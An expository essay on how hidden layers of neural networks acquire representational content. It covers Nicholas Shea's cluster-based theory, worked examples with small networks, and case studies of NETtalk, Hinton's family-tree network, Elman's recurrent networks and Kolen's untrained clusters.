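# How hidden layers in neural networks get their content from the training task and from the inputs that activate them

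## Hidden layers and the problem of what they represent

An artificial neural network is a set of simple computing units joined by weighted connections and usually arranged in layers. Input units take in numbers that describe a case, output units give the answer, and any layers in between are hidden layers. A programmer decides what the inputs and outputs stand for, but not what the hidden units stand for. Training shapes how the hidden units behave, and researchers have to work out afterwards what they represent.

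It isn't obvious what determines the content of a hidden state. The philosopher Nicholas Shea proposed an explicit rule in his doctoral thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003). Very roughly, a hidden state represents the property that the inputs activating it share and that matters to the training task. A network small enough to compute by hand shows why we need such a rule.

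### A network with six units

The network receives the brightness of two patches, left and right, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Its task is to sort pairs of patches into those that match (both dark or both bright) and those that differ. It has two input units, two hidden units called A and B, and two output units labelled "differ" and "match".

Every hidden and output unit does the same kind of sum. It multiplies each incoming value by the weight on that connection, adds up the results along with a constant called the bias, and puts the total through an activation function. The one used here is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1: σ(−3) is about 0.05, σ(0) is 0.5 and σ(3) is about 0.95. Suppose training has left the network with these weights:

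- A = σ(6 × left + 6 × right − 3)
- B = σ(6 × left + 6 × right − 9)
- differ = σ(8A − 8B − 4)
- match = σ(−8A + 8B + 4)

When the left patch is bright (0.9) and the right one is dark (0.1), unit A gets 5.4 + 0.6 − 3 = 3, so its activity is 0.95. Unit B gets 5.4 + 0.6 − 9 = −3, so its activity is 0.05. The forward pass ends at the two outputs. The "differ" output gets 7.6 − 0.4 − 4 = 3.2 and comes out at 0.96, while the "match" output gets −3.2 and comes out at 0.04, so the network's answer is correct.

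The sigmoid matters because it is non-linear, meaning that its graph is not a straight line. Without it, each layer would only scale and add, and two such layers are equivalent to one. A single such layer cannot do this task, because w₁ × left + w₂ × right + b would have to be positive for pairs that differ and negative for pairs that match. White–black and black–white pairs require w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Black–black and white–white pairs require b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, contradicting the first sum.

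In supervised training, a network's weights start out random, and the trainer supplies a training set of inputs paired with the desired outputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the example of a network that sorts photographs of faces by sex, with an input unit for every pixel and an output unit for each of the two categories. After each photograph, the training algorithm compares the actual outputs with the desired ones and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have reduced the difference. If training goes well, the network generalises, meaning that it also gives correct answers for inputs that were not in the training set.

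In the patch network, suppose that early in training the "differ" output is 0.3 when it should be 1, an error of 0.7. If a hidden unit was active at 0.6, one common version of the rule (with a step size of 0.1) raises the weight from that unit to the output by 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042. Weights further back need one more step, which gives backpropagation its name. For each hidden unit, the algorithm multiplies each output error by the weight from that unit to the output, adds up the results, and scales the sum by how sensitive the unit currently is to its input. The algorithm uses a target for each output but has none for the hidden units.

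### Patterns as points

The hidden layer has two units, so any pattern of activity across it is a pair of numbers, which we can plot as a point on a plane. That plane is the layer's activation space. A layer with 300 units has a 300-dimensional activation space, which nobody can draw, but distances work the same way. Here are the points for seven training pairs.

| Left | Right | A | B | "Differ" output |
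|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.03 |

The points form three clusters, which are groups of points that lie close together and far from the other groups. Mixed pairs lie near (0.95, 0.05), dark pairs near (0.1, 0) and bright pairs near (1, 0.9). The inputs don't group this way. In raw brightness values, the mixed pair (0.9, 0.1) is 1.06 away from the mixed pair (0.2, 0.9) and only 0.80 away from the dark pair (0.1, 0.1). In the hidden layer, those distances become 0.04 and 0.81. The hidden layer therefore places close together two inputs that were far apart and need the same answer.

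Shea describes a whole network as taking points scattered in the input layer and bringing them, layer by layer, into the right groups at the output. Closeness matters because the next layer applies the same fixed weights to whatever it receives, and two nearby points give it nearly the same values. This doesn't require an absolute scale of distance, and the edges of a cluster can be vague. Clustering is not guaranteed. Shea presents it as something modellers often find after training, so each network has to be checked for it.

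### Why the outputs look easy

The meaning of the "differ" output is clear. The trainer decided that it should be high when the patches differ and low when they don't, and the training algorithm corrected the network against that standard. A high output for two white patches is therefore wrong by that standard. This meaning is enough to train a supervised network. As Shea admits, though, it comes from the person who built the system, and a full theory would eventually have to explain where such meanings come from when there is no builder.

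One approach is to treat a hidden unit like an output, collecting the inputs that strongly activate it and taking it to represent whatever they have in common. This works tolerably well in the patch network, where unit A is high whenever at least one patch is bright and unit B is high when both are. But Shea argues that in larger networks it tends to give each unit a long, miscellaneous list of properties joined by "or". It also makes the meaning of every pattern depend on the meaning of every unit, so adding one unit changes the meaning of every pattern.

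This is partly a dispute about vehicles. A vehicle is the physical state that carries a content, described without mentioning that content. The content is what the state represents, and it determines when the state is correct and when it is mistaken. The same vehicle can carry different contents, as Shea (2018) illustrates in *Representation in Cognitive Science* with the letters "barn", which name a farm building in English and mean "child" in Swedish. In the network, "A near 0.95 and B near 0.05" describes a vehicle, and "one patch is bright and the other dark" is a candidate for its content. The choice of vehicle narrows the choice of content, because unit A alone is just as active for bright pairs as for mixed ones, while the cluster near (0.95, 0.05) contains only mixed ones. Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, urges theorists to be explicit about which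 kind of thing in a network they think bears content, and proposes the cluster. Townsend (2023) discusses this proposal alongside approaches based on polytopes (flat-sided regions of activation space) and on structural resemblance.

A sceptic could object that nobody needs contents to predict a network's outputs, because the weights and the activation function determine what it will do with any input. Shea replies in the thesis that the weights of one network don't explain why it gets *new* cases right, or why another network with quite different weights gets them right too. If new inputs fall into the clusters formed in training because they share some property with the training inputs, then that property explains the success. This reply depends on evidence that networks do behave this way.

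### Correlation comes too cheap

Perhaps a hidden state represents whatever it correlates with. A state F carries correlational information about a condition G when the occurrence of F changes the probability of G, that is, when P(G | F) ≠ P(G). Smoke carries information about fire in this sense. If half the pairs in the training set differ, the probability that a pair differs is 0.5, but it rises to 1 given that the hidden layer's activity lies in the mixed cluster.

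However, a state carries this sort of information about many things at once. The mixed cluster also raises the probability that the total brightness is close to 1, that at least one patch is dark, and that the input units have certain values. Representation is more selective, and it can be wrong. A belief that there is a fire can be false in a way that smoke without fire cannot. A state misrepresents when it occurs but what it represents does not hold, and any account of content must allow for this.

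An animal might have an internal state that dogs usually trigger. Suppose it meets 100 dogs, 90 of which trigger the state, and 50 horses on dark nights, 10 of which also trigger it. Intuitively, the state means *dog*, and the animal mistook a horse for a dog ten times. But the state correlates better with the wider condition *dog or horse on a dark night*, since the probability of a dog given the state is 0.9 and the probability of one or the other is 1. If the state's content is the wider condition, the animal made no mistakes. This is the disjunction problem (a disjunction is an "or" statement). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces its best-known form to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Jerry Fodor.

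One solution that uses only probabilities is to reverse the question and compare how likely the state is given each condition. The probability is 0.9 given a dog, 0.2 given a horse on a dark night, and 100/150, or about 0.67, given either one. *Dog* now has the highest value, so the ten horses count as errors. Correlations can therefore leave room for mistakes.

But the repair creates another problem. Suppose the state occurs exactly when a certain pattern of light falls on the animal's retina. Then the probability of the state given the pattern is 1, which is higher than 0.9, so the theory implies that the state represents the retinal pattern instead of a dog. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober examined eight basic theories that fix content by causes and probabilities alone, along with 240 hybrids of them. Some could explain why the state represents *dog* rather than the disjunction,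 and some could explain why it represents *dog* rather than the retinal pattern, but none could explain both. That doesn't rule out every conceivable theory of this kind, but it is a good reason to look for something beyond causes and probabilities.

### Grey patches, and two factors

The patch network makes an error similar to the one in the case of the horse on a dark night. When the input is two identical mid-grey patches, (0.5, 0.5), unit A receives 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 and unit B receives 3 + 3 − 9 = −3. The hidden activations are then (0.95, 0.05), the same as for the input (0.9, 0.1), so the "differ" output is 0.96 even though the patches are identical.

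Whether the hidden layer was also wrong depends on what the mixed cluster represents. If it represents that the patches differ, the hidden layer was wrong. If it represents that the total brightness is about 1, the hidden layer was right and the mistake came in the step from hidden layer to output. The training inputs don't settle which it represents, because every training pair that landed in the cluster had both properties. Shea retells a similar story about a network trained to spot tanks in photographs. It did well until someone tried it on a new batch. The original pictures with tanks had all been taken in the morning and those without tanks in the afternoon, and the network had become sensitive to the light. No one published the case, so it is better treated as an illustration than as evidence.

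It is tempting to let the task decide: the trainer wanted "differ", so the cluster means *differ*. Consider, however, another network with the same layout and the same training set but these hidden weights:

- A = σ(8 × left − 8 × right − 4)
- B = σ(8 × right − 8 × left − 4)

This network computes "differ" as σ(8A + 8B − 4) and "match" as σ(4 − 8A − 8B). It sorts all seven training pairs correctly, and also gets the grey patches right, but its hidden layer is very different from the one in the table. Pairs with a brighter left patch produce states near (0.9, 0), pairs with a brighter right patch produce states near (0, 0.8), and matching pairs, dark or bright, produce states close to (0, 0). Both networks perform the same task, so the task can't explain why one state stands for a brighter left patch and another for a mixed pair. To tell those apart, one has to look at which inputs produce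 which state.

The input factor is what a hidden state's activating inputs contribute to its content, and the task factor is what the network's training task contributes. The input factor alone leaves too many properties that the state could represent, and the task factor sets a standard for the outputs without determining what the hidden states represent. The question is whether the two factors together can determine this. For the grey patches, an answer would have to establish whether the hidden layer made a mistake or only the output did.

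## Cluster analysis of trained networks

Researchers were sorting hidden activity into clusters years before Shea proposed that clusters carry content. They wanted to know how a trained network performed its task, and they used cluster analysis to find out which inputs produce similar activity in the hidden layer. The results are therefore evidence mainly about how inputs contribute to content. The task also affects the analysis, through the network's training and the researcher's choice of labels.

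### How to build a similarity tree

After training, the researcher freezes the weights, presents the samples again and records the activity of every hidden unit for each sample. The activities for each sample are the coordinates of a point in activation space. The researcher often averages the points for samples of one kind, such as all occurrences of one word. A program then computes the distance between every pair of points, joins the two nearest into a group, and keeps joining the nearest points or groups until only one group is left. These joins form a tree, with similar samples on neighbouring branches. The researcher then names each branch after what its samples have in common.

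Complete linkage, a common rule, defines the distance between two groups as the distance between their farthest members. Among the seven pairs from the first patch network, two of the mixed pairs join at a distance of 0.04, the two dark pairs and the two bright pairs each join at 0.06, and the third mixed pair joins the other two at 0.08. The mixed group is 0.89 from both the dark group and the bright group, so the program has to break an exact tie. Depending on how it does so, a researcher might name the resulting branch "at least one dark patch" or "at least one bright patch", and neither name would reveal anything about the network. The method returns a complete tree for any set of points, even randomly scattered ones, so the jump from 0.08 to 0.89 is better evidence of clusters than the tree's shape.

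Naming the lower branches also requires interpretation. In each of the three mixed pairs, the patches differ and their total brightness is close to 1. A researcher who knows the task will label these points "mixed", while one who thought the network was a light meter would label them "medium brightness". Because the labels draw on knowledge of the task, sensible labels are not independent evidence that the hidden states represent what the task is about.

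### NETtalk

The best-known tree comes from NETtalk, a network that converts English spelling into phonemes (speech sounds), which Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) described in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*. Its task was to produce the phoneme for the middle character in a window of seven, using the three characters on either side as context. Each position in the window has 29 input units, only one of which is on at a time, making 203 in all. These feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units. The network they analysed was trained on the 1,000 most common words in a pocket dictionary and gave the right phoneme 95% of the time.

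About a fifth of NETtalk's hidden units were highly active for any one input. One unit responded only to vowels, but most took part in several regularities at once, so the researchers analyzed patterns of activity across all the units. For each letter-to-sound correspondence, such as the letter *c* pronounced as *k*, they averaged the hidden activity over the training words, which gave 79 points in an 80-dimensional space. Cluster analysis arranged these points in a tree that completely separated vowels from consonants. Within those two groups, the vowels clustered mainly by letter, while the consonants followed a mixed pattern that depended more on sound. (Grouping by letter would put the *c* of "cat" next to the *c* of "city", and grouping by sound would put it next to the *k* of "kit".) Three networks with different starting weights produced much the same tree.

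The 79 points clustered in this work were averages of training samples, although Shea describes them as the samples themselves. The difference matters for his proposal because averages can form neat clusters even if the individual samples scatter widely. To get the averages, the researchers also had to sort the samples by their correct pronunciation before they computed any distances.

If clusters help to explain success on new inputs, then ideally both measurements would come from the same network. The published generalisation scores come from networks of other sizes or with other training texts:

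- A network with 120 hidden units reached 98% on the 1,000 common words, then got 77% of phonemes right across the full dictionary of 20,012 words, which includes those 1,000.
- A network with two hidden layers of 80 units scored 97% and 80% on the same two tests.
- A network trained on 1,024 words of a child's speech got 78% on the next 439 words from the same child.

These networks learned something general about English spelling. But a version with no hidden layer reached 82% accuracy on the 1,000 training words, so much of the mapping doesn't need intermediate categories.

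### What NETtalk's output units coded

How surprising the split between vowels and consonants is depends on what the network had to produce. According to Shea, each output unit stands for one phoneme. If so, all phonemes would be equally different from one another at the output, and the split would have emerged inside the network.

The original paper describes a different code. Of the 26 output units, 21 stand mostly for articulatory features, such as voicing or the position of a sound in the mouth, and the other five mark stress and syllable boundaries. The target for the *p* in "pet" turns on two feature units, labial and stop, and the target for *b* turns on those two plus voiced. The target for the vowel in "bake" turns on three others, tensed, medium height and a position near the front of the mouth. So *p* and *b* differ on one feature unit, and *b* and the vowel differ on six.

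No unit codes for "vowel", but three code vowel height. Nearly all vowel targets turn on at least one of these three, and nearly all consonant targets turn on none. The stress code also differs, since vowels get stress marks and other letters get arrows pointing towards the stressed syllable. The training targets therefore already contained the distinction between vowels and consonants, though not as a single label.

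A cluster of hidden states is weaker evidence for an emergent category when the sounds in it have similar targets. The same outgoing weights apply to every hidden state, so sounds with similar targets will tend to have similar hidden states. The course of training fits this explanation. Sejnowski and Rosenberg report that their network separated vowels from consonants early on and for a while babbled, producing one vowel for all vowels and one consonant for all consonants.

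The grouping of vowels by letter needs another explanation, since no output unit codes spelling. Two pronunciations of the letter *a* share an active input unit in the middle of the window. Even random weights would tend to give them similar hidden activity, especially after averaging over the surrounding letters. This part of the tree may therefore reflect the input code more than what the network learned. A tree from an untrained NETtalk would have helped separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include one.

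### A network for family relationships

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) had already described a cleaner test, with no similarities built into the input or output codes. The network was trained on two family trees of the same shape, one with 12 English people and one with 12 Italians. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "has aunt", it had to turn on the output units for the right people (Colin has two aunts). Each person had one input unit and one output unit, so neither code marked any two people as alike.

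The 24 person inputs fed six hidden units, and the 12 relationship inputs fed another six. Both groups fed a layer of 12 units, followed by a layer of six and then the outputs. The trees contain 104 facts. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them for 1,500 passes and tested it on the other four. It got all four right in one run and three in another.

The test had only eight answers, but simple association can't explain why seven were correct. During training, the person in each test question had appeared with other answers but never with the correct one, so a method that relied on direct correlations between inputs and outputs would have favored those other answers.

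Hinton interpreted individual units here, without cluster analysis. Only one person input is on at a time, so the difference between a hidden unit's responses to two people depends on just two weights, and he could read the unit's behaviour from a diagram of its weights. Unit 1 mainly separated English from Italian people. Unit 2 coded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and unit 6 coded a person's branch of the family. None of these properties was given in the training examples. To make the weights easier to read, he had shrunk every weight by 0.2% after each update, so that a weight stayed large only if it kept reducing the error.

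None of the six units for the first person coded that person's sex. Hinton thinks this is probably because each relationship word already settles the sex of the answer. An aunt is female whether she is Colin's or Charlotte's. One of the six relationship units did code the sex of the answer. He suggests that adding a word like "spouse" would have pushed the network to code the first person's sex too, because that would then help narrow down the answer. The paper doesn't report that experiment, but his suggestion clearly predicts that changing the task would change which properties of the same people the hidden layer codes.

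A similarity tree might have missed some of this structure. Because most of the units ignored nationality, English people and their Italian counterparts had very similar patterns. Colin's nearest neighbour could well have been Alfonso, who occupies the same place in the Italian family. The tree would then pair each English person with their Italian counterpart at the bottom, and it would have no separate English and Italian branches. Nationality would be a feature direction (a direction in activation space that represents a property), but people would not cluster by nationality.

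Hinton himself was wary of the labels. To avoid "awkward questions" about whether the network understands what "old" means, he suggested specifying the set of people for whom a unit is active. He held that good representations divide people into sets that make the regularities of the domain easy to express. On this account, the inputs determine the sets, and the task determines which sets are useful. This is close to a two-factor view, although he wanted to avoid talk of meaning.

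### Predicting the next word

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, applied cluster analysis to a simple recurrent network. After each step, the network copies its hidden activity into context units, which feed back into the hidden layer along with the next input. Hidden activity therefore depends on the current word and on what came before it.

The network had 31 input units, 150 hidden units and 31 output units, and its task was to predict the next word. A program generated 10,000 short sentences, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 words, using templates that combined word classes such as human nouns, fragile objects and food. The network's input did not include these classes. Each word had its own input unit, so the codes for "cat" and "mouse" were no more alike than the codes for "cat" and "smash".

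Nobody can predict the exact next word in such a stream, so after six passes through the training sentences Elman compared the network's outputs with the frequencies of the possible next words. The average cosine between the two was 0.916, where 1 would mean identical proportions. The score comes from those same sentences, so it doesn't measure generalisation.

He then averaged the hidden activity for each word over all its contexts and built a tree by clustering the 29 averages. The tree separated verbs from nouns. It divided the verbs by whether they take a direct object, and the nouns into animate and inanimate. Among the animate nouns, it separated humans from animals and large animals from small ones. Among the inanimate nouns, breakable things and food had their own branches.

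In the program's templates, the animate nouns are exactly the nouns that can be the subject of "eat", so "animate" and "can be the subject of *eat*" pick out the same branch. The second description is of something directly useful for predicting the next word. The network had no contact with anything animate, only with the order of words, so the branch does not show that the network represented animacy.

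Elman also reports in a footnote a concern, credited to Tony Plate, that averaging each word's hidden activity over its contexts could produce clusters by word class even if the network had learned nothing. Hidden activity depends on the preceding words, and words of the same class tend to follow the same kinds of words. Contexts therefore contribute similarly to the averages for two nouns, but differently to those for a noun and a verb. The recommended check is to cluster individual occurrences and see whether each lies closer to other occurrences of the same word than to those of different words.

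Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, moved on to sentences with relative clauses, such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats". This network had 70 hidden units and trained first on simple sentences, then on sets with a growing share of complex ones, up to 75%. On a newly generated set of sentences, the average cosine was 0.852, which is evidence that this network generalised.

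For this network, Elman used principal component analysis instead of cluster trees. It finds the directions along which the hidden states vary most. He thought trees show the space only indirectly and de-emphasize how one state leads to the next. He followed the network's path along these directions word by word, and found that one direction distinguished singular from plural subjects. In "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", the two paths stayed apart through the relative clause and came together at the main verb, after which the subject's number no longer affects what can follow.

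This looks like an effect of the task factor, but other distinctions lasted longer than the task required. When one relative clause followed another at the end of a sentence, the network was in a different state for each, although the same state would have been enough for prediction. Elman cites a similar result for a network trained on strings from a simple artificial grammar. A hidden layer can evidently carry differences that aren't needed for its task, and a theory of content has to specify whether those differences represent anything.

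### Clusters without training

Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, argued that recurrent networks have clusters before they learn anything. His example was the Reber grammar, a small set of rules for generating strings of letters. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had trained a network to predict the next letter of such strings, and their cluster analyses showed that its hidden activity encoded information relevant to prediction.

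Kolen ran an untrained recurrent layer of two units, with randomly drawn weights, on every Reber string of up to eight letters. The layer's states still clustered by the last two letters of the string. In the Reber grammar, those letters determine which letters can come next, so the untrained network looked as though it had learned the grammar's rules.

A calculation with a single hidden unit shows why activity clusters by recent input even without learning. Suppose the unit's recurrent weight is 1, so that its new activity is σ(old activity + input term). Two different histories can leave its activity at most 1 apart. The slope of the sigmoid is never more than 1/4, so if both histories continue with the same letter, the gap shrinks to at most 0.25, and after a second shared letter it is at most 0.0625. Different letters add different input terms, which move the activity to different values.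 For one unit, the gap is guaranteed to shrink for any recurrent weight between −4 and 4, and training usually starts from small weights.

Kolen still gives training a role. The output layer can draw only simple boundaries, so training may have to move the clusters to where those boundaries can separate them. He also accepts that cluster analysis may be justified for feed-forward networks, where activity never returns to an earlier layer. NETtalk and the family-tree network are feed-forward, so his argument doesn't directly apply to them.

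Shrinking explains only part of the 1990 word-prediction tree. It explains why different occurrences of "cat" lie close together, but not why "cat" lies near "mouse", because the two words have unrelated input terms. Plate's averaging effect might explain that. A tree from the same network before training would show how much of the structure must come from learning.

Clusters in untrained networks are also a difficulty for any theory on which clustering is enough for content. The random network's clusters carry a lot of correlational information about the last two letters, but the network has no task, so none of its states counts as a mistake yet.

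### From clusters to contents

A similarity tree can be evidence against a claim about content. In the second patch network, pairs with a brighter left patch lie far from pairs with a brighter right patch, and matching pairs lie between them. A tree would have no branch containing only the mixed pairs, so it would be hard to maintain that one cluster represents "mixed".

Confirming a claim is harder because when two properties go together in the samples, as animacy and being a possible subject of "eat" did, both fit the branch equally well. New samples that have one property without the other can help, but researchers have to think of them and run them through the network.

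Mistakes are another difficulty. The NETtalk network behind the tree still got 5% of its phonemes wrong, but the averages hid these errors because they were grouped by the correct pronunciation. NETtalk often confused the *th* of "thesis" with the *th* of "these", which differ only in voicing. Suppose the network gives "thesis" the voiced sound. If the hidden state for that sample lies among the voiced sounds, the error seems to have occurred by the time activity reached the hidden layer. If it lies among the unvoiced sounds, the output weights caused the error. Plotting individual samples could distinguish these cases, but only if we already assume that the clusters represent voicing. That assumption was also a problem with the grey patches.

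Finally, distance in activation space doesn't depend on what the next layer does with the activity. If we add a third hidden unit, C = σ(8 × left − 8 × right), to the first patch network and set its outgoing weights to zero, every output stays the same. But the pair (0.9, 0.1) is now 1.00 away from the other two mixed pairs and at most 0.95 from the bright ones, so the tree groups it with the bright pairs. The other two mixed pairs end up with the dark ones. A researcher could name these new branches, and the names would describe real differences in hidden activity that have no effect on the network's outputs. To discover that, the researcher would have to trace the outgoing weights, or change the activity and observe the output.

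## A rule that assigns content to a cluster

A similarity tree shows which inputs a hidden layer groups together, but a researcher still has to name the groups. Shea's theory replaces that judgement with a rule. Shea argues that some clusters have content and gives a procedure for working out what that content is. The theory grew out of dissatisfaction with the usual practice of interpreting a hidden layer one unit at a time.

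### The case against microfeatures

On this reading, a unit usually represents a property that has no name of its own. Philosophers call such a property a microfeature. A pattern of activity across the layer represents a blend of the active units' microfeatures, each weighted by how active its unit is.

Describing units by microfeatures tends to produce long "or" lists, and Shea also objects that microfeatures don't explain much. A useful description of hidden states should apply to networks with quite different weights, still describe something in the mechanism, and help explain why the networks get new inputs right. Microfeatures usually differ from one network to the next, and a list of the inputs that have activated a unit doesn't explain why the network gets the next input right.

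Microfeatures are also too easy to assign. Each unit in an untrained network responds more to some inputs than to others, so a researcher could write out a microfeature for it. Yet Shea sees no reason to think that a network with random weights represents anything. The same objection could apply to clusters, because Kolen found them in untrained recurrent networks. Those clusters have no content under the theory only because content depends on samples that a *trained* network classifies correctly, and on further conditions.

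Giving up microfeatures also helps with a challenge from Fodor, who asked what distributed representations are distributed over. He argued that if they are distributed over neurons, connectionism only describes how brains implement thought, and if they are distributed over simpler representations, it is the old idea that complex concepts consist of basic ones. Shea, in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, replies that a representation can be distributed over units that carry correlational information but don't represent anything. One of his examples is a network that sorts colours. Its builders measured the light each sample reflected at 12 wavelengths and wrote each reading as an eight-digit binary number, which gave 96 inputs. Each input is a single digit that makes no sense without the other seven in its number. Training works on the units, using the correlations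 they carry, and the clusters that form can be the first things in the hidden layer to have content.

### The argument from generalisation

The positive case begins with the fact that trained networks often classify new samples correctly. A sample is new if it produces a pattern on the input units that didn't occur in training, so a second photograph that produced an old pattern wouldn't count. Modellers have also often found that new samples fall into clusters that formed during training. When this happens, the network is processing the new sample in the same way as some of the old ones. This doesn't yet explain why that processing gives the right answer for a sample that played no part in training.

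Shea considers luck possible but very unlikely, given how many networks generalise. The better explanation is that the new sample shares some property with the training samples in its cluster, and that this property matters to the task. He therefore sets four conditions for ascribing content to clusters:

- The network classifies some new samples correctly.
- Those samples fall into the same hidden clusters as training samples.
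- They do so because they share a property with those training samples.
- That property is relevant to the task.

When all four conditions hold, the explanation of the network's success includes both the cluster and the property, and Shea argues that this amounts to treating the cluster as a representation of the property. He doesn't claim that every network meets them. A network that has merely fitted its training data fails the first condition, and its hidden states get no content.

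Shea also uses clusters to explain how modellers improve generalisation. Mozer and Smolensky (1989) used a method called skeletonization, in which they deleted the hidden units that mattered least to a trained network's performance and then retrained it on the same samples. This pushed the network towards solutions that also worked on new samples. Shea explains this by proposing that the deletions encourage clusters to form. That is a plausible conjecture, but testing it would require measuring clustering before and after.

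New input patterns can have something in common with old ones, so Shea is too quick to argue from their newness that the explanation can't appeal to input patterns alone. The pair of patches (0.85, 0.2) was not in the first patch network's training set, but its total brightness is close to 1, like that of the mixed training pairs, and this is enough to explain why it lands in their cluster. Shea's argument is stronger as a point about correctness. A fact about pixels may explain why a photograph lands where it does and what the output will be, but it can't by itself explain why the output is correct, because that depends on what the photograph shows.

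### From samples to a content

The rule itself works as a procedure:

1. Train the network until it gets most of the training samples right, then record the hidden activity for each sample, as in cluster analysis.
2. Drop the samples that the network still gets wrong, and group the remaining points into clusters.
3. For each cluster, list the properties that all its samples share.
4. Cross off any property that isn't distinctive of that cluster compared with the others in the layer.
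5. Of what is left, keep only properties that are causally or constitutively relevant to the properties the outputs represent.

A property is causally relevant when it helps bring about the output property, as being unripe helps make a fruit sour. It is constitutively relevant when it is part of what it is to have the output property, as having three sides is part of being a triangle. Shea applies the relevance test first, but the order of the three tests doesn't affect which properties pass.

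In symbols, let T be the set of training samples that the network classifies correctly, and let h(x) be the point in activation space that sample x produces. For a cluster C, let S(C) be the samples in T whose points lie in C. A property P is then a candidate for the content of C when it passes three tests:

- **Common:** every x in S(C) has P.
- **Distinctive:** no x in S(C′) has P, for any other cluster C′ in the layer.
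- **Relevant:** P is causally or constitutively relevant to whether samples have the output properties.

If P is the only property that passes, then for any sample x, old or new, the occurrence of h(x) in C represents that x has P. The cluster misrepresents x when h(x) is in C and x does not have P. (The thesis states the distinctiveness test less precisely, and this is a strict reading of it.)

A cluster's content is a complete claim about the sample the network is processing, roughly "this is P". No part of the hidden state stands for "this" or for "P", so Shea doesn't equate clusters with concepts, which make a claim only in combination with other concepts. The samples help to identify the clusters, but afterwards anyone can describe a cluster by its activity values alone, as the definition of a vehicle requires. Shea uses the proposal in the 2007 article to argue that connectionist networks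 do have representations. The article uses the term "vehicles" where the thesis uses "syntax".

The first two tests come from the input factor, and the third comes from the task factor. The task factor also matters before the third test, because only the task determines which samples count as correctly classified.

### Twelve photographs of fruit

Suppose a trainer wants a network to look at a photograph of fruit and work out whether people usually throw the skin away. The hidden layer has two units, and the output unit computes "discard skin" = σ(10A + 10B − 5). By coincidence, every citrus fruit in the training set lies on a white plate, and all the other fruit lie on black or blue ones. After training, the twelve samples produce this activity:

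| Fruit | Plate | A | B | "Discard skin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | white | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| Orange | white | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Grapefruit | white | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Mandarin | white | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| Ripe banana | black | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Green banana | blue | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Spotted banana | black | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Apple | black | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
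| Plum | blue | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Pear | black | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Grapes | blue | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Red banana | blue | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The network gets the red banana wrong, so step 2 removes it. The other eleven points form three clusters: citrus near (0.9, 0.1), bananas near (0.1, 0.9) and the rest near (0.1, 0.1). The red banana would have been in the last cluster, and since people don't eat its skin, the samples there would not all have had the property *has a skin that people eat*. With the red banana removed, that property passes all three tests, so the last cluster represents it and the red banana counts as misrepresented.

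For the citrus cluster, the candidates fare as follows:

| Property | Common | Distinctive | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains sugar | yes | no | no |
| Has a skin that people discard | yes | no | yes |
| Lies on a white plate | yes | yes | no |
| Is a citrus fruit | yes | yes | yes |
| Has a bitter, oily rind | yes | yes | yes |

The rule excludes the output property, because bananas have it too. The hidden layer divides the samples more finely than the output does, and the rule allows for that. The inputs alone narrow the candidates to three properties. The task then rules out the white plate, because the plate doesn't affect whether people eat the skin. If even one photograph had shown a plum on a white plate and fallen in the plum's usual cluster, the inputs alone would have ruled out the plate.

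But two properties still satisfy the rule: *citrus* and *bitter, oily rind*. The difference matters for a kumquat, a small citrus fruit with a sweet, edible rind. Suppose the network places it in the citrus cluster and so produces the wrong output. If the cluster represents *citrus*, the hidden layer was right and the error came later, but if it represents *bitter, oily rind*, the hidden layer was already wrong. Shea's wording implies that there is a single property to find, but the rule doesn't select one here.

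The hidden layer can also be wrong when the output is right. An avocado that falls in the citrus cluster is neither citrus nor bitter-rinded, so the hidden layer misrepresents it on either reading. The output is still correct, because people throw avocado skins away. Shea accepts such cases as lucky. The contents explain why the network usually succeeds, and they don't have to explain successes that depend on two mistakes cancelling out.

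### A lemon on a black plate

The table fits two different networks. In one, unit A responds to the look of citrus fruit, and in the other it responds to white plates. The networks respond differently to a photograph of a lemon on a black plate. The fruit-sensitive network maps the photograph to a point near (0.9, 0.1) and outputs about 0.99. The plate-sensitive network maps it to a point near (0.1, 0.1) and outputs about 0.05, which is wrong.

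The five steps use only the training samples, so they assign the same content to both networks. Even in the plate-sensitive network, the cluster near (0.9, 0.1) would represent citrus (or rind), and the network would count as misrepresenting a plum on a white plate as citrus. This is hard to accept, because that network isn't sensitive to citrus, and the only reason to assign it citrus content is that the trainer's task makes citrus relevant and the plate irrelevant.

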